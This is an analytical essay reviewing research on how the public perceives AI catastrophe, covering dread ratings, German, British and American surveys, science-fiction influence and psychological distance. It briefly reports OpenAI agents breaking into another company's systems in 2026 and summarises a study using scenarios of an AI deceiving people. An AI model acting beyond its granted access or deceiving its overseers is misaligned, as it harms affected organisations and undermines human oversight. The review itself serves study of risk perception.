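The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long criticized this tradition. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that newness matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that dread explains little of perceived risk. He adds that replications prove little when almost all of them use the same misleading method, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

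The 84% from 2013 is consistent with that last claim because it measures how well two factors summarise the nine qualities. The two factors explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk itself, and only for average ratings. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people before the analysis begins. Suppose that the public's average ratings of dread and of risk have a true correlation of 0.7 across hazards, and that on each scale individual quirks have three times the variance of the hazards. One person's ratings will then have an expected correlation of about 0.7 × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.18, and dread will explain only 3% of the variation in that person's ratings of risk. If researchers average the ratings of 75 people, the quirks mostly cancel out, the correlation rises to 0.7 × 1/(1 + 3/75), or 0.67, and dread appears to explain 45%.

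The paradigm's founders had studied this problem in the 1980s, well before Sjöberg's article. Slovic and colleagues took each hazard separately and asked whether the people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The correlation averaged 0.19, compared with 0.68 when they used each hazard's average ratings. For catastrophic potential, the average within-hazard correlation was 0.11. Slovic and colleagues called these results modest support for applying their theory to individuals.

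They also had two explanations for the low figures. Careless answers and differences in how people use a scale add noise that averaging would remove. And if everyone in a group dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some think it riskier than others do, even if it is the reason they all think it risky. Gardner and colleagues avoided the second problem in 1982 by seeking out people who disagreed about nuclear power. Their 367 respondents included environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the links between perceived risk and a hazard's qualities reappeared among individuals judging nuclear power alone.

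This reply works for the paradigm's original question of why society treats some hazards differently from others. Averages are the right evidence for that, and for whether the public as a whole finds AI more frightening than cars, but they are poor evidence about why one person fears AI and a neighbour doesn't.

The complaint about dread is harder to answer. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) surveyed 1,838 people in 28 countries, giving some emotionally worded questions and others neutral ones. Emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change people's estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and those estimates dominated the dread factor. Griffiths concluded that dread is mostly an unemotional measure of severity. If so, the paradigm's central finding is less surprising than it sounds, because it largely means that people think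 deadlier things are riskier.

### Two theories that expect opposite reactions

There is good psychometric evidence that people fear catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable hazards more than the hazards' records warrant, but only weak evidence that newness has the same effect. In the early data, familiarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk. In 2013, people saw less understood hazards as slightly less risky after accounting for dread, and this finding is closer to what the absurdity heuristic predicts.

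The two theories may also be about different judgements. All 30 items on the list existed, so participants never had to decide whether things like bicycles or nuclear reactors were real. The absurdity heuristic applies earlier, when a person decides whether an event could happen at all. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is pure fantasy can still rate it as fatal, uncontrollable and dreadful, just as a reader can call a fictional plague terrifying. High dread ratings for AI would count against the absurdity heuristic only if the same people also thought the catastrophe could happen.

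## Where does AI fall on the scales of dread and the unknown?

The 30 hazards in the classic psychometric studies did not include AI. Later researchers have had people rate it either as one entry in a long list of hazards or as dozens of separate applications and outcomes. Ratings vary so much between applications that a single score for "AI" is weak evidence of how people see a catastrophe. German respondents, for example, gave the destruction of humanity by AI a lower risk score than AI that decides whom to hire and fire.

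### AI as one hazard among a thousand

The Basel Risk Norms are a set of ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected them from English speakers on Prolific for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. Of the participants, 1,506 each rated how risky or safe 100 of the sources were, on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 each rated 20 sources, from 1 to 7, on nine qualities such as dread, newness and controllability. Each source received about 150 ratings of overall risk and 47 on each quality.

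The nine qualities together predicted 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. A single dimension that combined dread with fatal consequences had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, so it could account for 67% of the variation by itself. The second dimension explained hardly more of the differences between sources than the third, fourth or fifth did. It also wasn't a clean measure of the unknown, because newness and whether a risk was known were tied to the main dimension at least as closely as to the second.

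This casts doubt on placing AI on the usual two-dimensional map of dread and the unknown. Researchers can rate how new AI is, but newness doesn't belong to a separate "unknown" scale across a thousand hazards the way it did across 30.

Hussain and colleagues analyse the sources together and give AI's ratings only in a public data file, so the article doesn't show which hazards people see as most like AI. The ratings are also old, since the researchers finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each entry is only a word or two long, so one participant could read "artificial intelligence" as a chess program and another as a killer robot.

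### A label that covers many hazards

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided that ambiguity by using 71 specific statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. Their 1,100 participants came from an online panel and resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. Participants each rated 15 of the statements for how likely they were to come true and whether the outcome would be risky for them personally, useful, and positive or negative overall. About 232 people rated each statement.

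The researchers converted the six possible answers to scores from −100 to +100, which are not probabilities. A likelihood score of −20 means the average answer was the third of the six boxes, just on the "will not happen" side of the middle.

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 |
| determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −23.0 |
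| decides on hiring, promotions, and terminations | 24.5 | 58.0 | −29.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 33.6 | 52.8 | −10.4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 17.6 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 |
| independently drives automobiles | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 |
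| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39.4 | 2.3 | 29.4 |
| is humorous | −18.0 | −22.5 | −6.9 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 |

The average risk score of 34.7 is close to the score for a self-driving car. An AI helper scored 32 points below the average, and AI that determines warfare scored 32 points above it. The average also depends on which statements the researchers chose to include. Ten more statements about office tasks, each with the helper's score of 2.3, would have lowered the average to 30.7 even if respondents' opinions were the same.

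People may judge AI by whether it seems suited to a particular job. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues found that people's fear of AI in an occupation was related to a mismatch between the psychological traits they thought the job required and those they thought AI could have. That would fit the German ratings, in which AI scored 64.6 for risk as a judge and 20.9 as a diagnostician. People may want a judge to have a conscience but care less whether a diagnostic tool has one.

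Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, compared 25 mostly familiar applications of AI rather than future possibilities. They had 399 people from the United States and Britain each rate about half of the applications for risk and for value to society, from 1 to 5. Surprisingly, the published results show medical applications such as assisted surgery as the riskiest group (3.85), and chatbots for political propaganda as having the lowest risk (1.67) and the highest value (3.90). Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that people may not understand how such chatbots can mislead voters.

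A more likely explanation is that the labels for risk and value were switched somewhere in the analysis. One of the article's tables gives participants' average ratings across the applications as 2.99 for risk and 2.78 for value. Another table gives scores for six groups of the applications. Averaging those scores, weighted by the number of applications in each group, gives 2.79 for risk and 3.00 for value, almost the same two numbers reversed.

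If the labels in the table of groups are wrong, people rated propaganda chatbots the riskiest application, at 3.90, and a chess program the least risky, at 1.60. The medical applications would then be the most valuable group rather than the riskiest. That agrees with the German survey, where people rated medical diagnosis the most useful of the 71 possibilities and well below average in risk. Brauner and colleagues nonetheless cite the finding that people saw medical AI as particularly risky.

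In an earlier survey, Gabbiadini and colleagues asked 291 people, most of them young, about AI in general. AI scored 3.01 for risk, almost the same as the average for the separate applications, but 3.93 for value, more than a point higher. The two samples differed in age and nationality, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people may approve of AI as an idea more than of the things companies do with it.

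### A modest score for the end of humanity

In the German survey, "destroys humanity" ranked 28th of the 71 statements for personal risk. Loss of control and AI that makes hiring decisions both scored about 15 points higher, even though the destruction of humanity would kill the respondents too. A gap of roughly 10 points between two statements is too large to be chance if the ratings of each statement vary about as much as ratings in the survey as a whole.

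Participants may have multiplied how bad the outcome would be by how likely it seemed, but they didn't discount other improbable events in this way. They did lean towards thinking that people would lose control of AI, but that it would not destroy humanity within ten years. However, AI as a judge seemed even less likely than the destruction of humanity, with a likelihood score of −28.7, and was still among the five riskiest statements. Across all 71 statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance.

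The question's focus on personal risk doesn't explain much either. Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society, but dropped those answers from the analysis because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk (a correlation of 0.93).

The absurdity heuristic could explain the low score if some people thought the idea of extinction too ridiculous to be a risk at all. If 71% of people chose the highest risk and 29% chose the lowest, the score would be 42, almost exactly what the survey found. But it would also be 42 if nearly everyone chose a box slightly above the middle. Individual answers, rather than an average, are needed to tell whether people are divided about extinction or mildly worried by it.

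Some participants may have answered without much thought. On average they rated the destruction of humanity as slightly more useful than AI that makes valuable works of art (−29.4 against −37.6). The gap is small enough to be chance, but the destruction of humanity ought to have come last by a wide margin. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments. Someone who works through 15 short statements may tick "bad" for anything that sounds bad, without comparing how bad the outcomes are.

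Even so, the public took the possibility more seriously than a group of specialists did. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) compares the German answers with those of 119 academics who work on AI, most of them also in Germany. Their average risk score for the 71 statements was 19.3, and the public's was 34.7. The academics considered most of the developments more likely than the public did, but considered AI less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control.

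This is the opposite of what the Forecasting Research Institute found, where the public gave a large AI accident a lower probability than experts did. The academics were not a representative sample, because the researchers recruited them through their own contacts and from lists of conference speakers and authors. Of about 450 people invited, 139 began the survey. But the result shows that whether the public underestimates an AI risk depends on the risk and on which experts the public is compared with.

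Another survey, of 325 people, was about how a catastrophe might happen rather than the catastrophe itself. Participants read scenarios based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system deceives people and its ability to deceive depends on its intelligence. They rated each scenario's plausibility and estimated its probability. The researchers wanted to know whether the answers were related to the "Dark Triad", the personality traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

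Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the traits were related to answers about the deception scenarios. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how people saw the risks of today's more limited AI. These findings are about differences between individuals, so they can't show whether the public as a whole finds the scenarios believable. They do suggest that a person's view of deceptive AI may depend partly on what they expect of other people, which the nine psychometric qualities don't measure.

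### Does the unknown frighten people or reassure them?

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation, dread raised a hazard's perceived risk and the unknown lowered it by about as much. A hazard that scored 2 on both would have a perceived risk of 35.3 + 2 × 4.4 − 2 × 4.5, or 35.1, compared with 35.3 for an average hazard, which scores zero on both. As a rough prediction, if AI catastrophe follows the same rule, people who find it both dreadful and strange will be no more worried about it than about an average hazard.

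The middling German score for the destruction of humanity appears to fit that prediction, but other statements in the survey don't. The idea that AI would have its own consciousness is at least as strange, and participants thought it unlikely (−10.7), yet they gave it a risk score of 51.0. AI that can recreate itself scored 51.8. If strangeness always lowered perceived risk, both should have scored below familiar-sounding statements such as AI that flies aeroplanes, which scored 37.0.

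Differences between people give some support to the idea that the unknown is frightening. Germans who felt better prepared to understand and use AI saw slightly less risk in it, but the correlation (−0.18) accounts for only about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. Feeling prepared was more strongly correlated with seeing benefits (0.27), so these people may just like technology rather than be reassured by knowledge.

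If so, the affect heuristic would explain why they also saw less risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* reports that the correlation between a person's average ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 among the German public and −0.30 among the academics. The academics seem to have been more willing to call the same development both useful and dangerous. A member of the public who learns that AI is useful may conclude that it is also safe, although an AI system capable enough to be very useful might be more dangerous because of that capability.

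Gabbiadini and colleagues also found that people who claimed to know more about AI saw more value in it, but neither of their surveys found a statistically significant link between claimed knowledge and perceived risk. In YouGov's December 2024 survey of Americans, however, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than others that it would end the human race. Knowledge may make people readier to welcome ordinary uses of AI while making its extreme risks more believable. The surveys can't confirm this, because they were done in different countries with different questions. They also measured claimed knowledge of AI rather than experience using it.

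A better test would ask the same people to rate a specific AI catastrophe for dread, newness and probability. If newness makes people dismiss the catastrophe, those who find it newer should give it a lower probability than others who dread it equally, and if newness frightens them, they should give it a higher one. Brauner and colleagues' survey can't settle this because it had no scales for dread or newness, and a high score for risk is not the same as dread. A German who thinks AI will make bad hiring decisions may call them a high risk without dreading them. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire on AI in three areas of use, treats the perception of a threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear. In that study, people who perceived more of a threat did tend to feel more afraid.

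### From dread to support for regulation

In the early psychometric studies, people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. In a related question, Brauner and colleagues asked participants to choose one main focus for the governance of AI. Most often they chose human control and supervision (45.3%), compared with 13.0% for transparency and only 4.7% for robustness and security. Lack of control is part of dread, so a public that dreads AI would give this answer, but sensible people might also give it about any powerful machine. The question presupposed that somebody should govern AI, so it can't show how much regulation people wanted.

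Brauner and colleagues did not report whether the people who saw the most risk were the ones who chose human control. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey of Americans found no robust link between expecting extinction and supporting regulation. Dread may affect that support differently than beliefs about probability do, since people can want a safeguard against something terrible that they don't expect to happen.

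All these ratings predate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. If people see AI as an unknown risk, Slovic and colleagues' experiment with imagined accidents suggests that the break-in would have raised their estimates of its risk more than the harm it caused justified.

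## Does science fiction make AI catastrophe seem absurd or believable?

Most people have seen an AI catastrophe in fiction, though none has happened in real life. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

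Films could make an AI takeover easier to believe, as the availability heuristic predicts, or they could lead people to dismiss warnings of one as fantasy, as the absurdity heuristic predicts.

### Why stories might distort judgement

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He considers it a fallacy to treat such stories as evidence. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance, but a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill in the details, down to the colour of a character's earrings.

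Yudkowsky explains the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. If a story as detailed as *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures, it takes 98 bits to narrow the list to four and give the story a 25% chance of coming true. Anyone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will happen has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence. A sceptic who shows that it won't happen has ruled out only one future in 2¹⁰⁰ and learned almost nothing about the rest.

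Yudkowsky thinks people argue about AI as though the events of films had really happened on some other planet, even though they don't mistake the films for prophecy. Viewers of the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, when the films' nuclear war was due. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. He also thinks that when a conversation starts from *The Matrix*, it feels like entertainment and people stop treating the subject as a real problem. His essay therefore gives some support to both hypotheses, though his only evidence is his own experience of such conversations.

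Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a related error, which he called good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from novels and films, they will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good stories and underestimate the likelihood of dull ones. Audiences often see heroes fight off an army of robots but hardly ever see humanity die out suddenly with nothing to replace it, because that would be dull to watch. One of Bostrom's own scenarios would also make a dull story. People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

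Good-story bias implies that films make some AI catastrophes more believable and others less so. Bostrom suggested that people who notice the bias should lower their estimates for dramatic scenarios, raise them for boring ones, and possibly raise their estimate of existential risk as a whole. He offered the idea as a supposition and called the psychology of risk perception a messy field.

Research on narrative persuasion suggests that fiction can change beliefs. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that people who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to adopt beliefs that matched it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and adds that fiction has most influence where people have few other sources. Most people had few other sources on AI before chatbots became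 common. But the paper also notes that audiences do resist a story's message.

In a passage quoted in *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave argue that people build "synthetic experiences" out of fiction, which then affect how they understand the world. They reject the idea that audiences keep the facts in a story and throw away the fiction.

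Fiction may also change people's attitudes without making its events seem more likely. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments provided no evidence that the stories reduced political trust.

### Do people who know the stories believe them less?

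*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom before ChatGPT was released, and weighted the answers to represent the country. It presented eight common ideas about what AI might do, four hopes and four fears. Respondents said whether they had heard of each idea, then rated on scales from 1 to 10 how they felt about it and how likely it was to come true. In the table, "concerned", "likely" and "unlikely" each cover the three scores at that end of the scale.

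| AI might … | Had heard of it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make people over-reliant on machines and replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| make everyday life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| strengthen military power | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| make us prefer its company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
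| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The idea closest to the usual film plot is that computers might become more powerful than people, which Cave and colleagues call "uprising". Almost twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely. If resemblance to science fiction made people reject an idea, far fewer people should have thought this one likely. But the wording is mild, since computers could become more powerful than us without harming anyone.

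Across the eight ideas, the share of people who had heard of an idea and the share who thought it likely have a correlation of 0.82. This could be because familiar stories seem more probable, or because people hear more about developments that really are probable. The less familiar ideas also tended to be the more extreme ones, such as living forever, which people had good reason to doubt.

Nader and colleagues examined the connection with entertainment more directly in a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked to tick things that AI can do, 228 people (19%) ticked "take over the world" and 624 (51%) ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more or less likely than others to tick world takeover. That counts against both hypotheses, although people may have seen *The Terminator*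 without counting films as a source of information, and they may not know where their ideas come from.

Participants also judged how realistic the AI was in particular films and series:

| Portrayal of AI | Realistic | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 28.5% |
| *Her* | 54.2% | 30.5% |
| *Wall-E* | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| *Star Trek* | 36.6% | 46.9% |
| *Terminator* | 35.1% | 48.5% |
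| *Star Wars* | 33.3% | 52.0% |

More people called the AI in *Terminator* unrealistic than realistic, but they thought much the same of the friendlier machines in *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. People seem to have doubted robots in space or from the future whether or not the robots were hostile. They rated *Black Mirror* and *Her*, which are set closer to ordinary life, as much more realistic.

Nader and colleagues also report that people who found AI in entertainment realistic had 1.3 times the odds of believing that AI can take over the world. Of the 455 people who found it realistic, 108 (24%) held this belief, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who did not. The article gives a p-value of 0.005, but these counts give one of about 0.19, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The people who found AI in entertainment realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, so they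 can't simply have absorbed the gloomier plots.

None of this shows how films affect people's views, because people choose what to watch. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, came closer with an experiment they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that films were on their minds when they judged the weapons. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

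Neither the reminder of films nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference on a yes-or-no question is about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Only the most dedicated viewers showed this pattern, which suggests that for them the association with films increases alarm rather than ridicule, but findings in small subgroups often fail to replicate.

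The experiment also measured opposition to a weapon, which is different from belief in a catastrophe. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons because they think a machine shouldn't decide who dies, without expecting an uprising. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their answers in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to prevent unease. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024), whose survey included France, India and Japan, found that people knew little about weaponised AI but leaned against it and mostly supported regulation.

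These studies give fairly good reason to doubt that science fiction makes most people dismiss AI catastrophe. People in the British survey rated the most film-like idea as more likely than not, reminders of films did not reduce Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons, and the keenest viewers were the most opposed. The evidence that films make catastrophe more believable is much weaker because it is mainly correlational. Young and Carpenter's experiment found no overall effect, but films could still have this influence, since a reminder may add little to what people absorbed from them years earlier. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, and film plots may matter less now that people have other ways to learn about AI.

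### Armed robots or software

Films may influence what kind of catastrophe people imagine more than whether they believe in one. Cave and colleagues asked their British participants to describe AI as they would to a friend, before giving them any definition. Of the 622 who did, 156 (25%) mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and six of those named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. When Nader and colleagues asked for a one-word description of AI in the American survey, 36.7% chose a word such as "robot" or "android".

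Cave and colleagues attribute the confusion between AI and robots partly to films, which often give AI a body, and partly to the real overlap between AI and robotics. They worry that this confusion draws attention to gun-carrying robots and away from problems such as biased algorithms. It could also lead people to miss signs of loss of control. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 were software, and someone expecting armed robots might not recognise such an event as a warning.

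Cave and colleagues found that 38.7% of people in lower socioeconomic groups had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47.1% of people in higher groups. They had expected the lower groups to know the idea well, because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with pictures of the *Terminator* robot. The survey didn't establish who had seen these pictures, so it provides only indirect evidence about their effect.

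Films probably reinforce a habit people would have anyway, of attributing human-like minds to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that decades of science fiction have encouraged people to see AI as a near-human or superhuman mind. But it also describes a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched moving triangles and a circle saw a drama of pursuit, conflict and escape. This suggests that people would attribute motives to a talking machine even without films.

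Some people reject the film version of AI catastrophe but accept the danger. Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant called that kind of doomsday realistic, but said it would look nothing like the film. This person expected a system that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to turn the world to ash by accident while trying to optimise some product. A survey question about *Terminator* could have recorded this participant as either a believer or a sceptic.

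Yudkowsky's most serious complaint about borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imagination. An experiment on healthcare AI suggests that this depends on the stories. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write five-sentence stories about products such as stress monitors and mental-health chatbots, after first simulating the people involved and the consequences of their actions. In one simulation, a monitor gave a patient a stress score of 7.3 out of 10 during a therapy session and flagged possible "emotional masking" based on the patient's culture. The patient saw the score and became hesitant.

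Participants who read stories named harms spread fairly evenly across 17 types. Among those who read no stories, 79.1% of the answers were about privacy and well-being, two types that would together receive about 12% if answers were spread evenly.

These stories broadened people's thinking, while Yudkowsky expected *The Matrix* to narrow it. One reason may be that Zhao and colleagues used many small stories with different users and settings, whereas popular films repeat a few plots. But the participants were listing harms from medical products, and a longer list doesn't mean they thought any of the harms more likely. Stories about AI catastrophe might likewise help people imagine more ways it could happen without changing how likely they think it is.

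### Saying it in public

Rethink Priorities suggested that some Britons think AI could end humanity but keep quiet for fear of looking silly. AI's association with films could add to that fear, but the surveys by Cave and Nader can't test this, because their participants answered online, where no one was present to ridicule them. Some of the British participants may also have had a film in mind when they described AI but thought it too silly to mention.

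The debate over autonomous weapons shows how an association with films can be used against people who warn of a danger. Activists who want a ban call their movement the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and supporters of the weapons accuse them of using popular culture to scare the public. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for the campaign was the same whether she used that name or described it neutrally as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She thinks the phrase "killer robots" does affect press coverage. A film reference may bring a campaign attention, and give its opponents a way to mock it, without changing what the public thinks of its cause.

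An experiment could separately measure whether people believe a warning about AI catastrophe, how they picture the catastrophe, and whether they are willing to speak about it publicly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable format, in which people give their views on AI, read material about its risks, and then answer again. That study concerns human-like descriptions of AI, but researchers could test the effect of films by giving everyone the same warning, accompanied at random by a picture of the Terminator, a picture of a data centre or no picture. They could then ask participants how probable the catastrophe is and how they imagine it would happen, and invite them to sign a public letter about it under their own names.

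## Does AI catastrophe feel distant, and does distance lower concern?

There is little evidence that people worry less about AI because its effects feel distant. Polls suggest that people expect AI to affect society more than it affects them, and in films an AI catastrophe happens to other people in an invented future. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance. Weber's account of climate risk implies that it lowers concern, but the main theory of how distance affects thinking did badly in its largest test.

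### Construal-level theory

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory describes four kinds of psychological distance. An event may be far away in time, far away in place, likely to affect only people unlike oneself, or unlikely to happen. According to the theory, people think about distant things more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

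The theory doesn't directly predict that people will care less about distant things. Abstract thinking focuses on the purpose of an action, so someone who thinks abstractly about preventing a catastrophe might care more. Weber's prediction also holds only if abstractions arouse little feeling. Likelihood is an awkward case because people who think a catastrophe is improbable have a good reason to worry less, however they picture it.

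In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine everyday activities taking place either tomorrow or next year. Participants then chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each activity, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. People who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. Hundreds of experiments followed on the theory that people think more abstractly about distant things, and a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found a medium-sized effect.

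Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment on time and an early experiment on place, and designed similar experiments for social distance and likelihood. Altogether, they tested 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. In the table, a positive effect means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

| Type of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
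|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | No single original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | No single original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Of 19 activities, people who imagined next year chose the abstract description for an average of 9.41, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. With an effect of 0.08, a random person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than one from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, assuming a normal distribution. The original effect implied 74%. The reversed result for social distance came from a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions sounded more positive, and people favoured positive descriptions of someone similar to themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for this, the reversal disappeared.

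Earlier studies had a median of 70 participants, but an experiment would need 4,927 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08. Small studies can detect such an effect only when chance exaggerates it, so a literature made up mostly of positive results will overstate it. A 2024 reanalysis of the 2015 meta-analysis corrected for this bias and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

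*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory, attributing the failed replication to inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak instructions. It also reports a new study in which distance in time did have an effect. Inattention can't explain much, because Calderon and colleagues got the same estimate for time, 0.08, after they excluded people who had misunderstood the task. The commentary also objects that the replication never properly checked whether its instructions created a sense of distance. Calderon and colleagues did ask participants in one of the other experiments, who found "next year" much more distant than "tomorrow", but they didn't ask anyone else. Distance in time may therefore make thinking slightly more abstract, but the large effect in the original study now looks very doubtful.

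### The lesson from climate change

Distance could still lower concern in some other way, and climate researchers have studied that possibility for longer than AI researchers have. In 2012, Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon reported a representative British survey that measured all four kinds of distance. People who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects on distant strangers in developing countries were also more willing to act.

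Many campaigners concluded that they should make climate change feel local and immediate. In 2023 Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute argued that researchers had overestimated the problem of distance, because polls showed that most people already thought climate change was happening now and close to home. They also found that making climate change feel closer in experiments did not consistently make people more willing to act. The British correlation has other possible explanations. For example, people who already worry about climate change may notice more signs of it nearby.

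### Society, self and place

American polls often find that people expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also covers both kinds of impact, and *Polls* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 40% who expected a negative impact on society and 31% on themselves.

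This looks like optimism about one's own life, but another poll suggests a different explanation, that voters felt further from AI's benefits as well as its harms. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 38% of voters thought AI hurt people's daily lives and 33% thought it helped. For their own lives, the figures were 30% and 26%. In both cases, 54% of the voters who saw an effect thought it was harmful. But the share who saw no effect was 28% for people in general and 43% for themselves.

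Views about jobs show a similar gap. According to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, 58% of voters in November 2025 expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, but only 12% of employed voters were extremely concerned about losing their own job. Both answers can be reasonable, because a country can lose many jobs while most people keep theirs.

The gap doesn't appear in every poll. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac telephone poll in which 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, and 41% of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to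 AI.

We can learn little from these gaps about how people see extinction, because it would kill the respondents along with everyone else. In the October poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, but only 15% said AI was extremely bad for them personally. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% saw a high risk of extinction without calling AI extremely bad for them. They probably took the personal question to be about their lives now.

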